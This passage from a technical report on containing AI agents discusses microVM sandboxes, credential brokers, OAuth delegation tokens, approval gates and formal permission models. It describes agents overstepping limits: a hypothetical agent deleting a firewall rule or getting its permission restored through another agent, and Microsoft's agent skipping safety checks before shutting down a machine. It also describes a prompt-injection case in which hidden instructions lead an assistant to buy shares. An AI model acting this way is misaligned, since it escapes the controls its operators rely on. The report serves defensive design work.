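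Renting a harness from a cloud provider does not automatically achieve this. OpenAI notes that a remote harness may direct tools that run inside the customer's systems, in which case the customer must secure whatever part it runs.

### Microsoft's redesign

Microsoft says in its 2026 account of the redesign that it split Azure SRE Agent in two. A trusted runtime handles the model's reasoning and coordinates the work. The tools and any code the model writes run in a separate microVM for each agent. A narrow programming interface connects the microVM to the runtime.

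Inside its microVM, the agent can examine any file, start processes and install software. This freedom is acceptable because the policy is outside the microVM. The systems that create the microVM, supply its tools and manage its credentials do not share files with it, and the agent cannot change them from inside.

A boundary outside the microVM also blocks every outgoing connection except those Microsoft has allowed. Under the original design, the agent sent one of Microsoft's test images to a free text-recognition website. It can still attempt this from the microVM, but the boundary will block the request.

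Microsoft rejected containers because they share the host's kernel. It wanted a separate kernel for each agent, since the model might write any kind of code. It found that microVMs could start quickly enough for interactive use.

The design comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that programs cannot tamper with the reference monitor. It is harder to tell whether it meets his other requirements. The runtime does a lot, so it may be too large to verify completely. Microsoft also found after the redesign that its checks did not cover every route, because an action blocked through one tool was still possible through another channel. It has closed that gap but acknowledges that it continues to find others.

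### Using a credential without holding it

Isolation complicates the use of credentials. A tool inside the microVM may need a credential to prove its identity to a code repository or a cloud service. If the company puts that credential in the microVM, every script and software package there can read it.

Blocking unknown destinations only partly prevents theft, because a thief may be able to use an allowed one. An agent that works with GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, must be able to connect to it, and the same connection could be used to send a stolen credential to someone else's GitHub project.

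Microsoft solved this with a credential broker, in the form of a proxy that all outgoing requests pass through. When the agent uses git, a common tool for managing code, to upload a change, the process works like this:

1. Git asks for a credential in its usual way and receives a handle, a string that has no value outside the proxy.
2. Git includes the handle in its request to GitHub.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the tool call now in progress, that the request is going to the approved repository, that it is asking for the approved operation, and that nobody has used the handle before.
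4. If every check passes, the proxy adds a real, short-lived credential to the request and sends it on.

A handle for one repository does not work for another, and a handle for uploading code to one branch does not let the agent administer the repository. The handle stops working once the request is complete. The real credential never enters the microVM's files or memory, or the text the model reads. Microsoft did not have to rewrite git or its other tools, because they ask for credentials the same way as before.

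The proxy becomes a very sensitive component. It has to read each request to check the operation, so it needs access to traffic that would normally be encrypted end to end. It also controls the real credentials. An attacker who took over the proxy would have more power than one who took over a single agent.

Codex's cloud version protects credentials another way. It makes secrets available while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This is simple, but it does not work if the agent needs to log in to something during its task.

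*The Agent Access Model*, by Silverlock at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, proposes credentials that work only with a secret key held by the harness, so a copied credential is useless on its own. DPoP, an existing standard for this, requires the harness to prove that it holds the key each time it makes a request. The proof covers the web address and the type of request, but not the contents.

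That limitation would matter for R because changing a harmless firewall rule and opening a path to customer data might involve the same address and type of request, with only the contents different. Silverlock therefore calls for the harness to finalise the complete request, get permission for exactly that request, and send it unchanged.

None of these methods keeps every secret away from the agent. A log or configuration file may contain a password in plain text, and the agent may need to read that file to do its job. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before they reach the model, but it can only remove the secrets it detects.

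### R's routes to the firewall

Suppose the company gives R the same kind of setup, with a microVM, a restricted network and a broker. The table shows which controls would stop each of R's routes to a policy change.

| R's route | File rules in the sandbox | Network rule | Credential broker | Firewall's interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the harness's settings file | Stop it, if the file is read-only or outside the sandbox | No effect | No effect | No effect |
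| Call the firewall's interface from a script | No effect | Stops it, if the interface is not an allowed destination | Stops it, if the broker refuses to authorise the edit | Stops it, if the interface refuses this edit |
| Use a firewall tool that runs outside the sandbox | No effect | Stops it only if the tool's traffic passes the same rule | Stops it, if the tool must use the broker | Stops it, if the interface refuses this edit |
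| Ask P to restore R's permission | No effect | Stops it only if R cannot contact P | No effect on P's own credential | No effect on the grant itself |

The sandbox's file rules protect the settings file but not the firewall, because R can, without escaping from the sandbox, use an interface that the company has allowed it to reach. gVisor's developers make a similar point about network services in general: "A sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture."

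The network rule is the simplest way to protect the firewall. The company could leave the firewall's interface off the list of allowed destinations while R repairs a backup, and add it when an engineer asks R to repair the network. R then couldn't delete the firewall rule tonight, even with a credential that permits it.

But R might have a good reason to contact the firewall during a backup repair, since reading the rules would help it explain why the connection failed. A network control can usually identify where a request is going. Silverlock notes that it can tell a read from an edit only if the protocol reveals the difference or a trusted proxy can inspect the request. If reads and edits go to the same address over an encrypted connection, an ordinary network rule has to allow both or block both.

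The broker could authorise R to read rules but not to edit them. The firewall's interface could do the same, or could refuse edits to rules the security team has marked as protected. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. A check in the interface applies to every route into the firewall, including ones the company has forgotten.

Someone still has to decide which edits to refuse, and the broker, like the firewall, cannot rely on R's account of its task. In Silverlock's design, a person approves a template for each type of task in advance, and the system combines it with the authority of whoever starts the task. Together, these set a permission ceiling that the agent cannot raise while it works.

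Silverlock's ceiling can also fall during the task. If R needs to read customer records, the system could cut off R's access to outside destinations before showing it the data. This resembles Landlock's rule that a process can only become more restricted, but it applies to the whole task, including any work that R hands to other software. Lowering the ceiling would not protect the firewall rule, but it could limit what left the building if R removed the rule. *The Agent Access Model* is a design and gives no test results, and Cloudflare sells network services of the kind the design calls for.

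Silverlock also proposes that the harness and the network enforce limits separately, so that a fault in one does not disable the other. Both still rely on the same record of what the task allows, and both should refuse requests if that record becomes unavailable.

### Protected settings in Codex

Coding agents are an awkward case because their settings are often stored in the project folder they are supposed to edit. If Codex can write anywhere in the project, it can change its own settings files.

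By default, Codex can write only to its current project and to temporary folders. Within the project, OpenAI makes three folders and everything inside them read-only: ".git", which holds the project's version history, and ".agents" and ".codex", which hold material for the agent itself. OpenAI promises this protection for ".agents" and ".codex" if they exist, so a cautious company would create them before the agent starts. A separate settings file, "config.toml", stores the user's general defaults and is usually in the user's home folder, outside the project.

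The operating system enforces these limits on the commands that Codex runs. On macOS, Codex uses the built-in Seatbelt feature. On Linux, it uses seccomp and bubblewrap, a tool that gives a program a restricted view of the machine. Enforcing a file rule this way requires no judgement, whereas Claude Code's auto mode relies on a second model's judgement to block changes to permission settings.

Administrators and users can still weaken the protection. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, in which people write named profiles of file and network rules. A profile based on the standard one keeps ".codex" read-only unless its author overrides this. OpenAI advises against writing a profile from scratch because it may lack the standard protections.

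If any file that Codex loads still contains an old sandbox setting, Codex normally uses that setting and ignores the new profile. An administrator could write a strict profile and not realise that it has no effect.

Companies can prevent some of these mistakes with a centrally managed list of allowed profiles. Users cannot select a profile that is not on the list, even one that OpenAI adds in a later version. The list limits Codex's permissions as long as neither the user's account nor the agent can edit it.

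A sandbox that stops an agent from changing a file may still let the agent read it. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for Codex users, reports that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost any file on the computer, however Codex was configured. OpenAI's documentation for the new profiles includes rules that deny reading. Duke's finding is a good reason to test such a rule before relying on it, especially for files that contain credentials.

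The sandbox applies to commands, but Codex can also act through connected apps. For these, OpenAI relies on approval, and Codex always asks before using a tool labelled as destructive. If the company connected a firewall tool that its developer had not labelled correctly, this safeguard might not apply.

Some agents offer lists of allowed and forbidden commands instead of, or as well as, a sandbox. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, such a list cannot block what it does not match. A rule against one firewall command will miss a script that has the same effect, whereas a network rule applies to both.

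### What isolation costs

Start-up time is a weaker argument against giving each agent a virtual machine than it used to be. *Firecracker* reports a start-up time of about 100 milliseconds, or 150 including the request to create the microVM, and describes single machines running hundreds or thousands of microVMs. A person waiting for R would hardly notice the delay. Idle sandboxes also use resources. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* advertises a way to save them and resume them in milliseconds, although this is the project's own claim about its software.

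A sandbox can break tools that an agent needs. A program in gVisor can use only the Linux features that the Sentry includes. According to AWS, Firecracker does not support graphics processors or direct access to other hardware, so it would not suit an agent that trains models or processes video. Ordinary development tools can also fail if the sandbox stops them from reading system files or downloading packages.

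Sandboxes can also interfere with each other. Codex's Linux sandbox may not work inside a container that blocks the system features it needs. In that case, OpenAI suggests relying on the container for isolation and switching off Codex's own sandbox. The container is then the only barrier, and a malicious project could steal anything inside it, including Codex's credentials. Switching off Codex's sandbox also removes the read-only protection for its settings.

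Maintaining the list of allowed destinations probably takes the most ongoing work. By default, Codex gives its commands no network access. If an administrator turns on access without also turning on the network filter, those commands get unrestricted connections. With the filter on, Codex blocks every destination until someone allows it, and it still blocks an allowed name that resolves to a private address.

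The company's storage server is probably on a private network, so these defaults would block R's connection test until an administrator added the server's exact address. R might attribute the failure to the firewall when its own sandbox was the cause. OpenAI advises making it clear which control blocked a task and what would justify an exception. That information could prevent R from making a wrong diagnosis, as well as save time.

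Each exception also gives the agent another place to send data or make changes. If the list of exceptions is too short, R cannot do its job, and staff may move the work to an agent with fewer controls. If the list allows every public address, the network rule does little to stop data from leaving the company.

Silverlock suggests using records of past tasks to adjust the limits. A permission that many successful tasks never used might be unnecessary, while a request that the system repeatedly blocked might be legitimate. He cautions that neither pattern is proof, because an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. The system therefore only proposes changes, and a person responsible for the policy decides whether to accept them. Accepted changes apply only to tasks that start later.

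## How agents pass authority to each other, and where a gate can stand

A sandbox that lets R send messages to P, the permissions agent, cannot stop R from asking for its firewall permission back. How authority passes from one agent to the other determines whether any control can check that request.

### Three forms of delegation

Two agents can share a credential. If R lends its account to a helper agent, the firewall cannot tell the two apart, and its log will record the helper's edits as R's. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard, calls this kind of arrangement impersonation.

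R could instead give the helper a credential that covers only part of R's authority and may record that the authority came from R. If the helper only has to read the backup logs, its credential would allow only that.

R can also delegate a task without passing on any authority. It posts a request in the operations team's shared channel, explaining that the backup cannot run without a firewall permission. P reads the request, finds it reasonable and grants the permission with its own credential.

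| Form of delegation | Credential the target system receives | What the target system can learn about the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credential | The first agent's | Nothing, because the request appears to come from the first agent |
| Narrower credential | A new one, covering part of the first agent's authority | Who delegated what to whom, if the issuer includes it |
| Plain message | The second agent's | Nothing, because the second agent appears to act on its own account |

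When R posts its message, the permission service receives P's credential, the operation, R's account and the current policy, just as it would if P were doing routine maintenance. It never receives the message, which carries no authority and sets no limits. The channel keeps a copy, which an investigator could later match to the grant by comparing their times. VentureBeat (2026) reports a handover between Slack agents that seems to have worked this way, in which one agent posted a fault and another committed the fix.

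Agents that share a memory may not need to send messages to influence each other. Microsoft warns that a user can teach a shared agent a habit that persists and later affects the session of someone with more authority.

### Token exchange and the actor claim

OAuth has a standard way to issue a new credential and record the handover. It relies on an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. Suppose R holds a token that names the engineer as the subject, the person R is working for, and R as the actor. If R sends P a task together with this token, the exchange works like this:

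1. P sends the authorisation server R's token and a second token that identifies P. It also names the system it wants to use and the permissions it wants.
2. The server checks both tokens and applies the company's policy on who may act for whom.
3. If the policy allows the delegation, the server issues a new token for that system.
4. P presents the new token to the permission service, which decides whether to carry out the request.

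The new token might contain these entries:

```
{
  "sub": "engineer",
  "aud": "permission-service",
  "scope": "grant-log-access",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-P",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-R" }
  }
}
```

The first three entries give the subject, the system that should accept the token, and the permissions. The "act" entry, known as the actor claim, names P as the current actor and R, nested inside it, as an earlier one. If P had sent R's token without identifying itself, Jones and colleagues would class the exchange as impersonation.

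Under the standard, a system that receives the token may base its access decision on the subject and the current actor, but not on the earlier actors in the nested history, which are included only for information. The permission service therefore cannot refuse every request that began with R and still follow the standard. The authorisation server can refuse them, because R is still the current actor in the token that P sends it, so the exchange is a natural place for a delegation gate.

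A company can also limit in advance who may act for the subject by naming a party in an optional token entry called "may_act". If the engineer's token named only R, the server could refuse P. The entry does not state the purpose for which the party may act.

Token exchange does not guarantee that authority narrows. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting the scope and lifetime of delegated tokens, but they leave the decision to whoever runs the server. The exchange also leaves the original token valid, and cancelling that token does not automatically cancel the new one, so an engineer who stops R may have to stop P separately.

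*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes making the actor claim consistent across several kinds of token. Many companies currently identify the actor by the registered software that requested the token, which fails if several agents share one registration. The draft gives every actor an identifier that is unique to its issuer and recommends a label for its type, such as "AI agent". This would give a delegation gate better information, but the draft deliberately leaves each company to decide whether its gate should let a particular actor act for a particular person.

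### Tokens that their holders can narrow

Token exchange involves the authorisation server at every handover. Okta, which sells identity software, points out that nobody can restrict an ordinary OAuth token after it is issued without going back to the server. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that its holder can restrict without contacting the server.

A macaroon is a token with a list of conditions, called caveats. It relies on a message authentication code (MAC), a short code that only someone with the right key can compute. The service that issues the macaroon has a secret key, *k*, and the codes form a chain:

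code₀ = MAC(*k*, identifier)

code₁ = MAC(code₀, caveat 1)

code₂ = MAC(code₁, caveat 2)

The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and only the latest code. To add a caveat, the holder uses the latest code as the key to compute the next code. Whoever receives the new macaroon can add more caveats in the same way. Removing caveat 2 would require code₁, and nobody can feasibly work back from code₂ to code₁. When the macaroon returns to the service, the service recomputes the chain from *k*, compares the final code and checks that the request meets every caveat.

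R could take a macaroon for the backup system, add the caveats "read only" and "expires in ten minutes", and give the restricted copy to a helper without contacting anyone. R would still have the broader original, and a helper that obtained it could ignore both caveats, so the agents' environments must keep their tokens separate.

Macaroons are also awkward to use across many systems, because every system that checks a macaroon needs the secret key, which also lets that system create new ones (Asor, 2026, *Agent Delegation Chain*). Biscuit, a later alternative, avoids the shared secret but uses its own data format, which is not an internet standard. Okta, itself an identity provider, reports that no major provider natively supports macaroons or Biscuit.

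### The intersection rule

Both kinds of token can enforce attenuation, the rule that delegated authority may narrow at each step but never widen. Let A₀ be the set of actions open to the root of a chain, here the engineer. Let Sᵢ be the scope of the task at step *i*, meaning the actions that the task allows. An agent then receives only what its parent has and its task allows:

Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ ∩ Sᵢ

A short proof by induction shows that no agent in the chain can exceed the engineer's authority:

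- Before any delegation, the authority is A₀, which cannot exceed itself.
- Suppose that after *k* steps, Aₖ lies within A₀. The next agent receives Aₖ ∩ Sₖ₊₁. An intersection contains nothing that is missing from Aₖ, so Aₖ₊₁ lies within Aₖ and therefore within A₀.

The same argument applies to every branch of a delegation tree, so a hundred agents working together still cannot take a kind of action that the engineer had no authority to take.

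Spending limits need separate treatment. If the engineer may spend $100 and four agents each receive a token for up to $100, every token is within the engineer's authority, but the agents could spend $400 between them, so some service has to keep a running total of what they spend.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) applies an intersection rule to a live record of who has delegated to whom. An agent may use a resource only if the agent's authority traces back to a user who may use that resource, the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation, and the resource falls within the delegation. The system checks the record at each request, so the agent loses access when its session ends. This avoids tokens that stay valid after the task is finished.

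They also distinguish six types of delegation, which a company can combine:

- **Full:** the agent may do everything the delegator may do.
- **Scoped:** it may use only some of the delegator's actions or resources.
- **Conditional:** it may act only in stated circumstances, such as from inside the company's network.
- **Temporal:** its authority starts or ends at a set time.
- **Depth-bounded:** authority may pass through only a fixed number of further agents, possibly none.
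- **Group:** several principals must agree, such as two out of three.

A depth limit of zero would stop R from passing its authority to a helper, but not from posting in the shared channel, because P already has its own authority.

### How valid steps can still change the policy

The intersection rule prevents authority from growing along the chain, but it does not remove dangerous authority that was there from the start. Suppose the engineer may edit firewall rules, and whoever translated "restore the backup" into a scope included that action in case the network was at fault:

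| Principal | Task | Resulting authority |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | None | Read backup logs, restart backups, edit firewall rules, read customer records |
| R | Restore the backup | Read backup logs, restart backups, edit firewall rules |
| Helper agent | Clear the network block | Edit firewall rules |

The helper deletes the firewall rule. This changes the security policy, even though every token was valid and each agent had less authority than the one before it. If R's scope had omitted firewall edits, no agent below R could have gained permission for them through the chain. The protection therefore depends on the scope, and Ibrahim and Li acknowledge that what counts as a narrower scope varies by field.

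A policy change can also alter the next chain's starting point, A₀, which the proof assumes stays the same. An agent whose authority includes granting permissions could give R's account a new permission tonight, and tomorrow's chain could then start with a larger A₀ without either chain breaking the rule.

P's authority, however, does not come from R, so the proof does not cover a request in the shared channel. The company could require P to stay within the authority of whoever asks, but R asks because it lacks a permission. Under that rule P could never grant R anything new, which would defeat the purpose of a permissions agent. Attenuation can show that authority has stayed within a limit, but someone has to decide when to raise the limit, and for P that decision belongs at a delegation gate.

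*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes meta-permissions, which govern which permissions an agent may grant. For example, P might be allowed to give agents access to backup logs but not to the firewall. Like a permission ceiling, a meta-permission works only if P cannot edit it. The paper also suggests that an agent consult an external verifier before passing on permissions, because an agent that can do a task may not be able to judge who else should do it. The paper does not test its framework.

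### A gate at the handoff or at the effect

The company can place a gate where R hands the task to P, or where P's action would take effect.

A gate at the handoff can consider which agent is asking, for whom and why. It can stop a bad plan before P, or any agent that P calls, does any work. But P has not yet chosen its steps, so a request that sounds harmless, such as getting the backup working, might lead P to grant access to a log or to the firewall. The gate also has to recognise the handoff, which is difficult in a channel full of status reports, questions and requests.

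A gate at the effect receives the exact operation and its target, here a firewall permission for R. It works the same way whether P acted on R's message, a planted instruction or its own misunderstanding. Like OpenAI, Microsoft wants controls close to each effect, because an agent can change its plan between any two tool calls and may reach the same effect through three different tools. However, the gate may lack information about how the request began, and it has to cover every system that matters.

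| What happens | Gate at the handoff | Gate at the effect |
|---|---|---|
| R asks P for the firewall permission | Can stop it | Can stop it |
| R asks P to get the backup working, and P decides to grant the permission | Probably lets it through | Can stop it |
| R deletes the rule with its own permission | Does not apply | Can stop it, if the gate covers firewall edits |
| A harmful plan reaches several agents as separate, harmless-looking tasks | May miss it | May miss it, if each action also looks harmless |
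| An agent's reply contains an instruction that the first agent follows | Misses it, if it checks only outgoing requests | Can stop the resulting action |

Okta describes a demonstration by the security researchers Unit 42 in which a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news. The reply contained a summary and hidden instructions, and the assistant bought ten shares while the user saw only the summary. The original request was ordinary, so a gate on it would have let it through.

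If the company can maintain only one gate for policy changes, the better place for it is where the change takes effect, because a gate there also covers an agent acting alone. The handoff is still the best place to record the original task and who requested it. If that record is passed along with the request, the gate can compare what P is about to do with what the engineer asked for.

### Rules, models and people as deciders

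A rule produces the same result every time, however persuasive the request. If the company forbade P from granting firewall permissions to any agent, R's explanation would make no difference. Microsoft prefers fixed enforcement to a model's judgement. But without reliable information about the task, a rule, like R's standing permissions, would treat tonight's deletion and tomorrow's clear-out the same way.

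A deciding model can read the log, the support ticket and the description of the firewall rule, and the material that misled R may mislead it too. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents may be reluctant to challenge a request, and that a misunderstanding can spread down a long chain because no agent finds a clear reason to refuse. They also warn about systems that depend on only a few underlying models. If the deciding model is the same as R's model, its agreement is weak evidence that R is right.

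A person can call the security team to ask why the rule exists, and can answer for the decision. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that an agent's approval makes no one responsible unless the organisation has assigned responsibility in advance. A company that lets a model open its firewall should therefore name the person who answers for the model's decisions.

However, people are slower, and how accurately they judge such requests is an empirical question. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which frequent requests lead reviewers to approve without much thought. They recommend letting routine work proceed and asking for more careful review when the stakes or uncertainty are high.

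Okta recommends sending the request to the person through a channel the agents don't control, such as a notification on the person's phone. If P could write to the approval system, it might be able to approve its own request.

### How many approvals a tree of agents needs

VentureBeat advised companies to require human approval for every delegation until a trust mechanism exists for handovers between agents. For R and P, this means a person makes one decision, which is little work to protect the firewall.

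The number grows quickly if agents divide work among other agents. Suppose one agent hands parts of a task to four others, each of those hands work to four more, and each of those does the same again. The number of delegations is:

4 + 4² + 4³ = 4 + 16 + 64 = 84

At one minute per decision, a reviewer would spend 84 minutes on a single task. Giving each agent five children instead of four would raise the number of delegations to 155. An agent that replaced a failed helper would need another approval.

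Other ways of placing the approvals give very different totals for the same tree. Suppose each of the 64 agents at the bottom makes two changes to production systems, and two of those 128 changes alter a security policy:

| What needs a person's approval | Number of approvals |
|---|---|
| Every delegation | 84 |
| Only the delegations from the first agent | 4 |
| Every change to a production system | 128 |
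| Only changes to a security policy | 2 |

Moving the gate to the effect saves work only if some effects can proceed without a person's approval, because approving every change takes longer here than approving every delegation. Approving only the first agent's four delegations takes little work, but the reviewer then has no say over what the other 80 agents are asked to do.

VentureBeat's rule also does not cover R's original edit, because R can delete the firewall rule without delegating anything. The company would need a separate control for that edit.

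### Microsoft's alternative to blanket approval

Microsoft argues that if a person must approve every meaningful action, that person is still operating the system one click at a time. Its own Azure SRE Agent can read without approval, but a person must still approve every change, and the system blocks deletions.

Microsoft is still building the third layer of its design, which is meant to reduce the number of changes that wait for a person's review. A guard outside the agent's reasoning scores each proposed action on the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The agent could restart a disposable test machine without waiting if the evidence was good. An action on a critical system, or one with weak evidence, would go to a person.

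An earlier mistake explains the emphasis on evidence. Microsoft had told the agent to shut down virtual machines and release their resources only after five safety checks. Once, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent went ahead because it recalled a similar case in which the action had been safe. It had the authority to shut the machine down, but two of the checks were missing. The action also took a path that the approval policy did not cover, so a more careful reviewer would not have helped.

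The same approach might stop R. The log shows that the firewall rule blocks the backup, but not why somebody added the rule. A guard that required evidence of that reason would send the request to a person, while one that checked only whether deleting the rule would fix the backup would probably let the request through. Microsoft calls this approach the least settled part of its design and gives no error rates for it.

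The fourth layer deals with whose authority an agent uses. Microsoft gives people four roles. Readers may observe the agent, users may also talk to it, operators may manage shared settings, and administrators may approve or delegate high-privilege actions. Before the agent starts to reason, the caller's role determines which tools, memory and credentials it receives. The environment may narrow the caller's authority, but the agent must never widen it.

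If the company applied this rule to P, an engineer without firewall authority could not use P's broader authority by sending a request through R. The rule would not block an engineer who had firewall authority. If an alert started R at night with nobody present, there would be no caller whose role could set the limit, so the company would have to rely on the guard in the third layer.

Tomašev and colleagues also want the level of control to depend on the risk. Low-stakes work could run on standing permissions, while high-stakes work would need access that ends with the task, and a person's approval where appropriate. For long chains, they propose that at certain points an agent must either accept liability for everything below it or stop and ask the person at the top to renew its authority. Since an agent cannot pay for damage, its operator would in practice have to bear the liability.

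### What MCP, A2A and the IETF drafts cover

VentureBeat presented its advice as a stopgap because, it said, OAuth and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have no trust mechanism for delegation between agents. Since 2020, OAuth has had an actor claim, which records a handover but does not determine whether it was appropriate. VentureBeat's statement is therefore fair to OAuth only if a trust mechanism must both record handovers and determine whether they are appropriate.

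MCP is a common way to connect agents to tools and data. Tomašev and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it gives a caller full access to a tool, with no built-in way to restrict the caller to, say, reading, and no policy layer for long delegation chains. Ibrahim and Li note that MCP relies on OAuth 2.1 for access, so it inherits OAuth's scopes and their limits. According to Okta, MCP has since November 2025 included an option that puts a company's identity provider in charge of consent. Microsoft found another gap when a tool server expanded what it offered after the company had accepted it, and MCP could not detect the change.

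Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol through which agents find each other and exchange tasks. Tomašev and colleagues found that it had no standard place for proof that an agent completed its task properly, such as a chain of digital signatures. It also lacked a structured way to agree on a task's scope beforehand, so agents would have to do this in ordinary language. To fill these gaps, the researchers suggest adding a field to A2A's task record for the proof the delegator requires, and a step in which agents submit signed bids before the delegator assigns the task. They also suggest a new token, based on macaroons or Biscuit, that lets an agent pass on a restricted part of its access instead of a raw key or an open MCP session.

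Most current standards work is taking place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Its OAuth group added agents acting for users to its formal remit in June 2026, according to *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a July draft that counts several dozen individual proposals in the area. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it.

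Some of the drafts focus on recording the delegation chain. Token exchange does not define how to preserve and check a path across several exchanges, and one IETF draft on actor chains addresses this gap. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a verifiable record of each delegation inside the token. *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026) is broader and applies existing OAuth methods to agents, including agents that other agents call.

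Other drafts let an agent narrow a token without contacting the server:

- Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, lists the tools an agent may use and restricts the values it may give them. A token for a firewall tool could thus allow edits to one named rule only.
- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization*, tie each token to a key held by its user, who can sign a more restricted token for the next agent.
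- Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, has the receiving system check every link and reject the whole chain if any link widens the authority.
- Asor's later version, *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, lets any system that enforces access check that no step increased the scope, amount or duration of the authority.

These formats could give a gate reliable information about a chain, and the restrictions on tool values could keep a well-written scope very narrow. But they do not help while P can act on a channel message with its own credential. To prevent this, the company would have to configure the permission service to refuse any grant from P that arrives without a token for the original task. R's message could still prompt P to investigate, but P could not change R's permissions based on the message alone.

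## What formal models of agent permissions prove

Attenuation proves one property of a delegation chain. Several models from 2026 cover more, including an agent's files, the order of its actions, and changes to the agent itself. None addresses the general question of whether a right can ever leak, which Harrison and colleagues proved undecidable. The models can give definite answers because they check one configuration or one request at a time, but each answer depends on assumptions that a company would have to make true.

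### ClawLess and nested permissions

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an agent can attack any security mechanism and that something it reads will eventually turn it malicious. The system therefore runs the agent on a user-space kernel such as gVisor and checks the agent's system calls against a policy, without relying on the agent's cooperation.

Entities in the model include files, processes and network connections. Three scopes can hold permissions over an entity: the monitor that enforces the policy, the agent, and an inner sandbox for scripts that the agent downloads or writes. Read, Write and Append have their usual meanings. Visible lets a scope refer to an entity, such as a password, without seeing its contents. NoExecute is a restriction, but the model counts it as a permission. More trusted scopes should run less unknown code, so this keeps the pattern that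 more trust brings more permissions.

The main rule, with Perm(*e*, scope) for the permissions that a scope has over entity *e*, is:

for every entity *e*: Perm(*e*, Sandbox) ⊆ Perm(*e*, Agent) ⊆ Perm(*e*, Monitor)

The script sandbox may have only permissions that the agent also has, and the agent only those that the monitor has. This configuration for R's settings file breaks the rule:

| Scope | Permissions over R's settings file |
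|---|---|
| Script sandbox | Read, Write |
| Agent | Read, NoExecute |
| Monitor | Read, Write, NoExecute |

The sandbox has Write permission but the agent, R, does not. R could not edit its settings directly, but it could write a script to edit them and run that script in the sandbox.

A developer can find such mistakes with z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Given the configuration and the statement that some entity breaks the rule, z3 either finds such an entity or shows that none exists. Lu and colleagues give an example using a separate rule, that the agent must have NoExecute over every entity so that scripts run only in the sandbox. If a developer lets the agent execute a script itself, the solver reports a violation.

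A configuration can satisfy the main rule and still let R edit its own policy. Suppose the developer removes Write from the sandbox and gives it to the agent. Each scope now has no more access than the scope above it, so the check passes. To protect the policy file, the company has to add a rule that denies the agent Write and Append. It also needs a rule for the folder, because in the model, creating and deleting files are permissions over the folder.

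Some ClawLess rules depend on what the agent has already done. For example, a policy can cut off outgoing connections once the agent has read a sensitive file, similar to Silverlock's falling ceiling.

The solver checks the policy but not the software that enforces it. A compiler translates each permission into rules about system calls, and Linux often has several calls for nearly the same operation. If the translation misses one of them, the policy can pass the check while a file it should protect remains exposed. Lu and colleagues also assume that gVisor and the hardware have no vulnerabilities, although they acknowledge that no software or hardware is free of them. They report no tests of the system.

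### Forbidden combinations of actions

An agent may have good reason to read customer records or to send email, but a company may not want it to do both in one task. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) builds a model around such combinations. In the model, every tool call passes through a gateway outside the agent. The gateway records who delegated to whom, what each agent may do, how much of its budget the delegation chain has used, and which types of action have already taken place in the session.

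An agent's scope consists of resources, action types, classes of data, and a list of forbidden pairs of action types. At each delegation, the gateway narrows the first three and combines the lists of forbidden pairs, so prohibitions accumulate down the chain. Budgets limit quantities such as the number of irreversible actions, and whatever the chain has already used counts against each new agent's budget.

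Let *H* be the set of action types that the session has already used. The gateway admits a new action *a* only if:

{*t*, type(*a*)} ∉ *X* for every *t* in *H*

The composition theorem assumes that each outcome the company wants to prevent, such as data theft, requires at least one particular pair of action types. If *X* contains such a pair for every outcome, no sequence of admitted actions can produce any of them. A sequence that did would have to include both actions of some pair in *X*. When the second action came up for a decision, the first would already be in *H*, so the gateway would refuse the second.

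The theorem needs three conditions:

- **An adequate list.** *X* must cover every outcome the company wants to prevent. Someone has to think of these outcomes in advance and classify each tool's actions correctly.
- **One decision at a time.** Suppose one helper agent asks to read customer records while another asks to send a file outside the company. If the gateway checks both requests before recording either, both can pass. It has to record the first decision before it makes the second.
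- **A fixed list.** *X* cannot change during the session. A declared task may lift the ban on a pair that it explicitly needs, but only before the session starts.

Some attacks avoid every forbidden pair of actions by adding an intermediate step, for example by copying a confidential document and then sending the copy to a colleague. The model also supports forbidden sequences of three or more actions to cover these attacks.

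Muruaga tested the gateway on InjecAgent, a standard set of 1,054 attack cases. With the full list, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but with one pair missing from the list, 39.9% of them succeeded. The other 510 cases involved direct harm, and 60.4% of those succeeded even with the full list, because one permitted action was enough to cause the harm.

A second test used AgentDojo and inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result did not depend on whether the attack would have worked on the model. Data theft fell to zero, but 18 of 609 attacks still succeeded. Fourteen of these used the same type of action as the legitimate task, and the other four succeeded because of a missing pair. The controls also lowered the agent's task completion rate, by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated human approval and by 13.9 points when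 the gateway refused every action that needed approval.

These results are encouraging for preventing data theft, but Muruaga wrote the restrictions for benchmarks whose attacks were already public, whereas a company would have to write its own before seeing the attacks. The gateway also doesn't keep its history between sessions, so an agent can read a document in one session and send it in another. Nobody has yet checked the proofs by machine.

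### A ceiling that evidence cannot raise

In Muruaga's model, an agent's authority can only shrink during a session. A company may instead want to give an agent more freedom as it proves reliable. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) allows this under a fixed limit.

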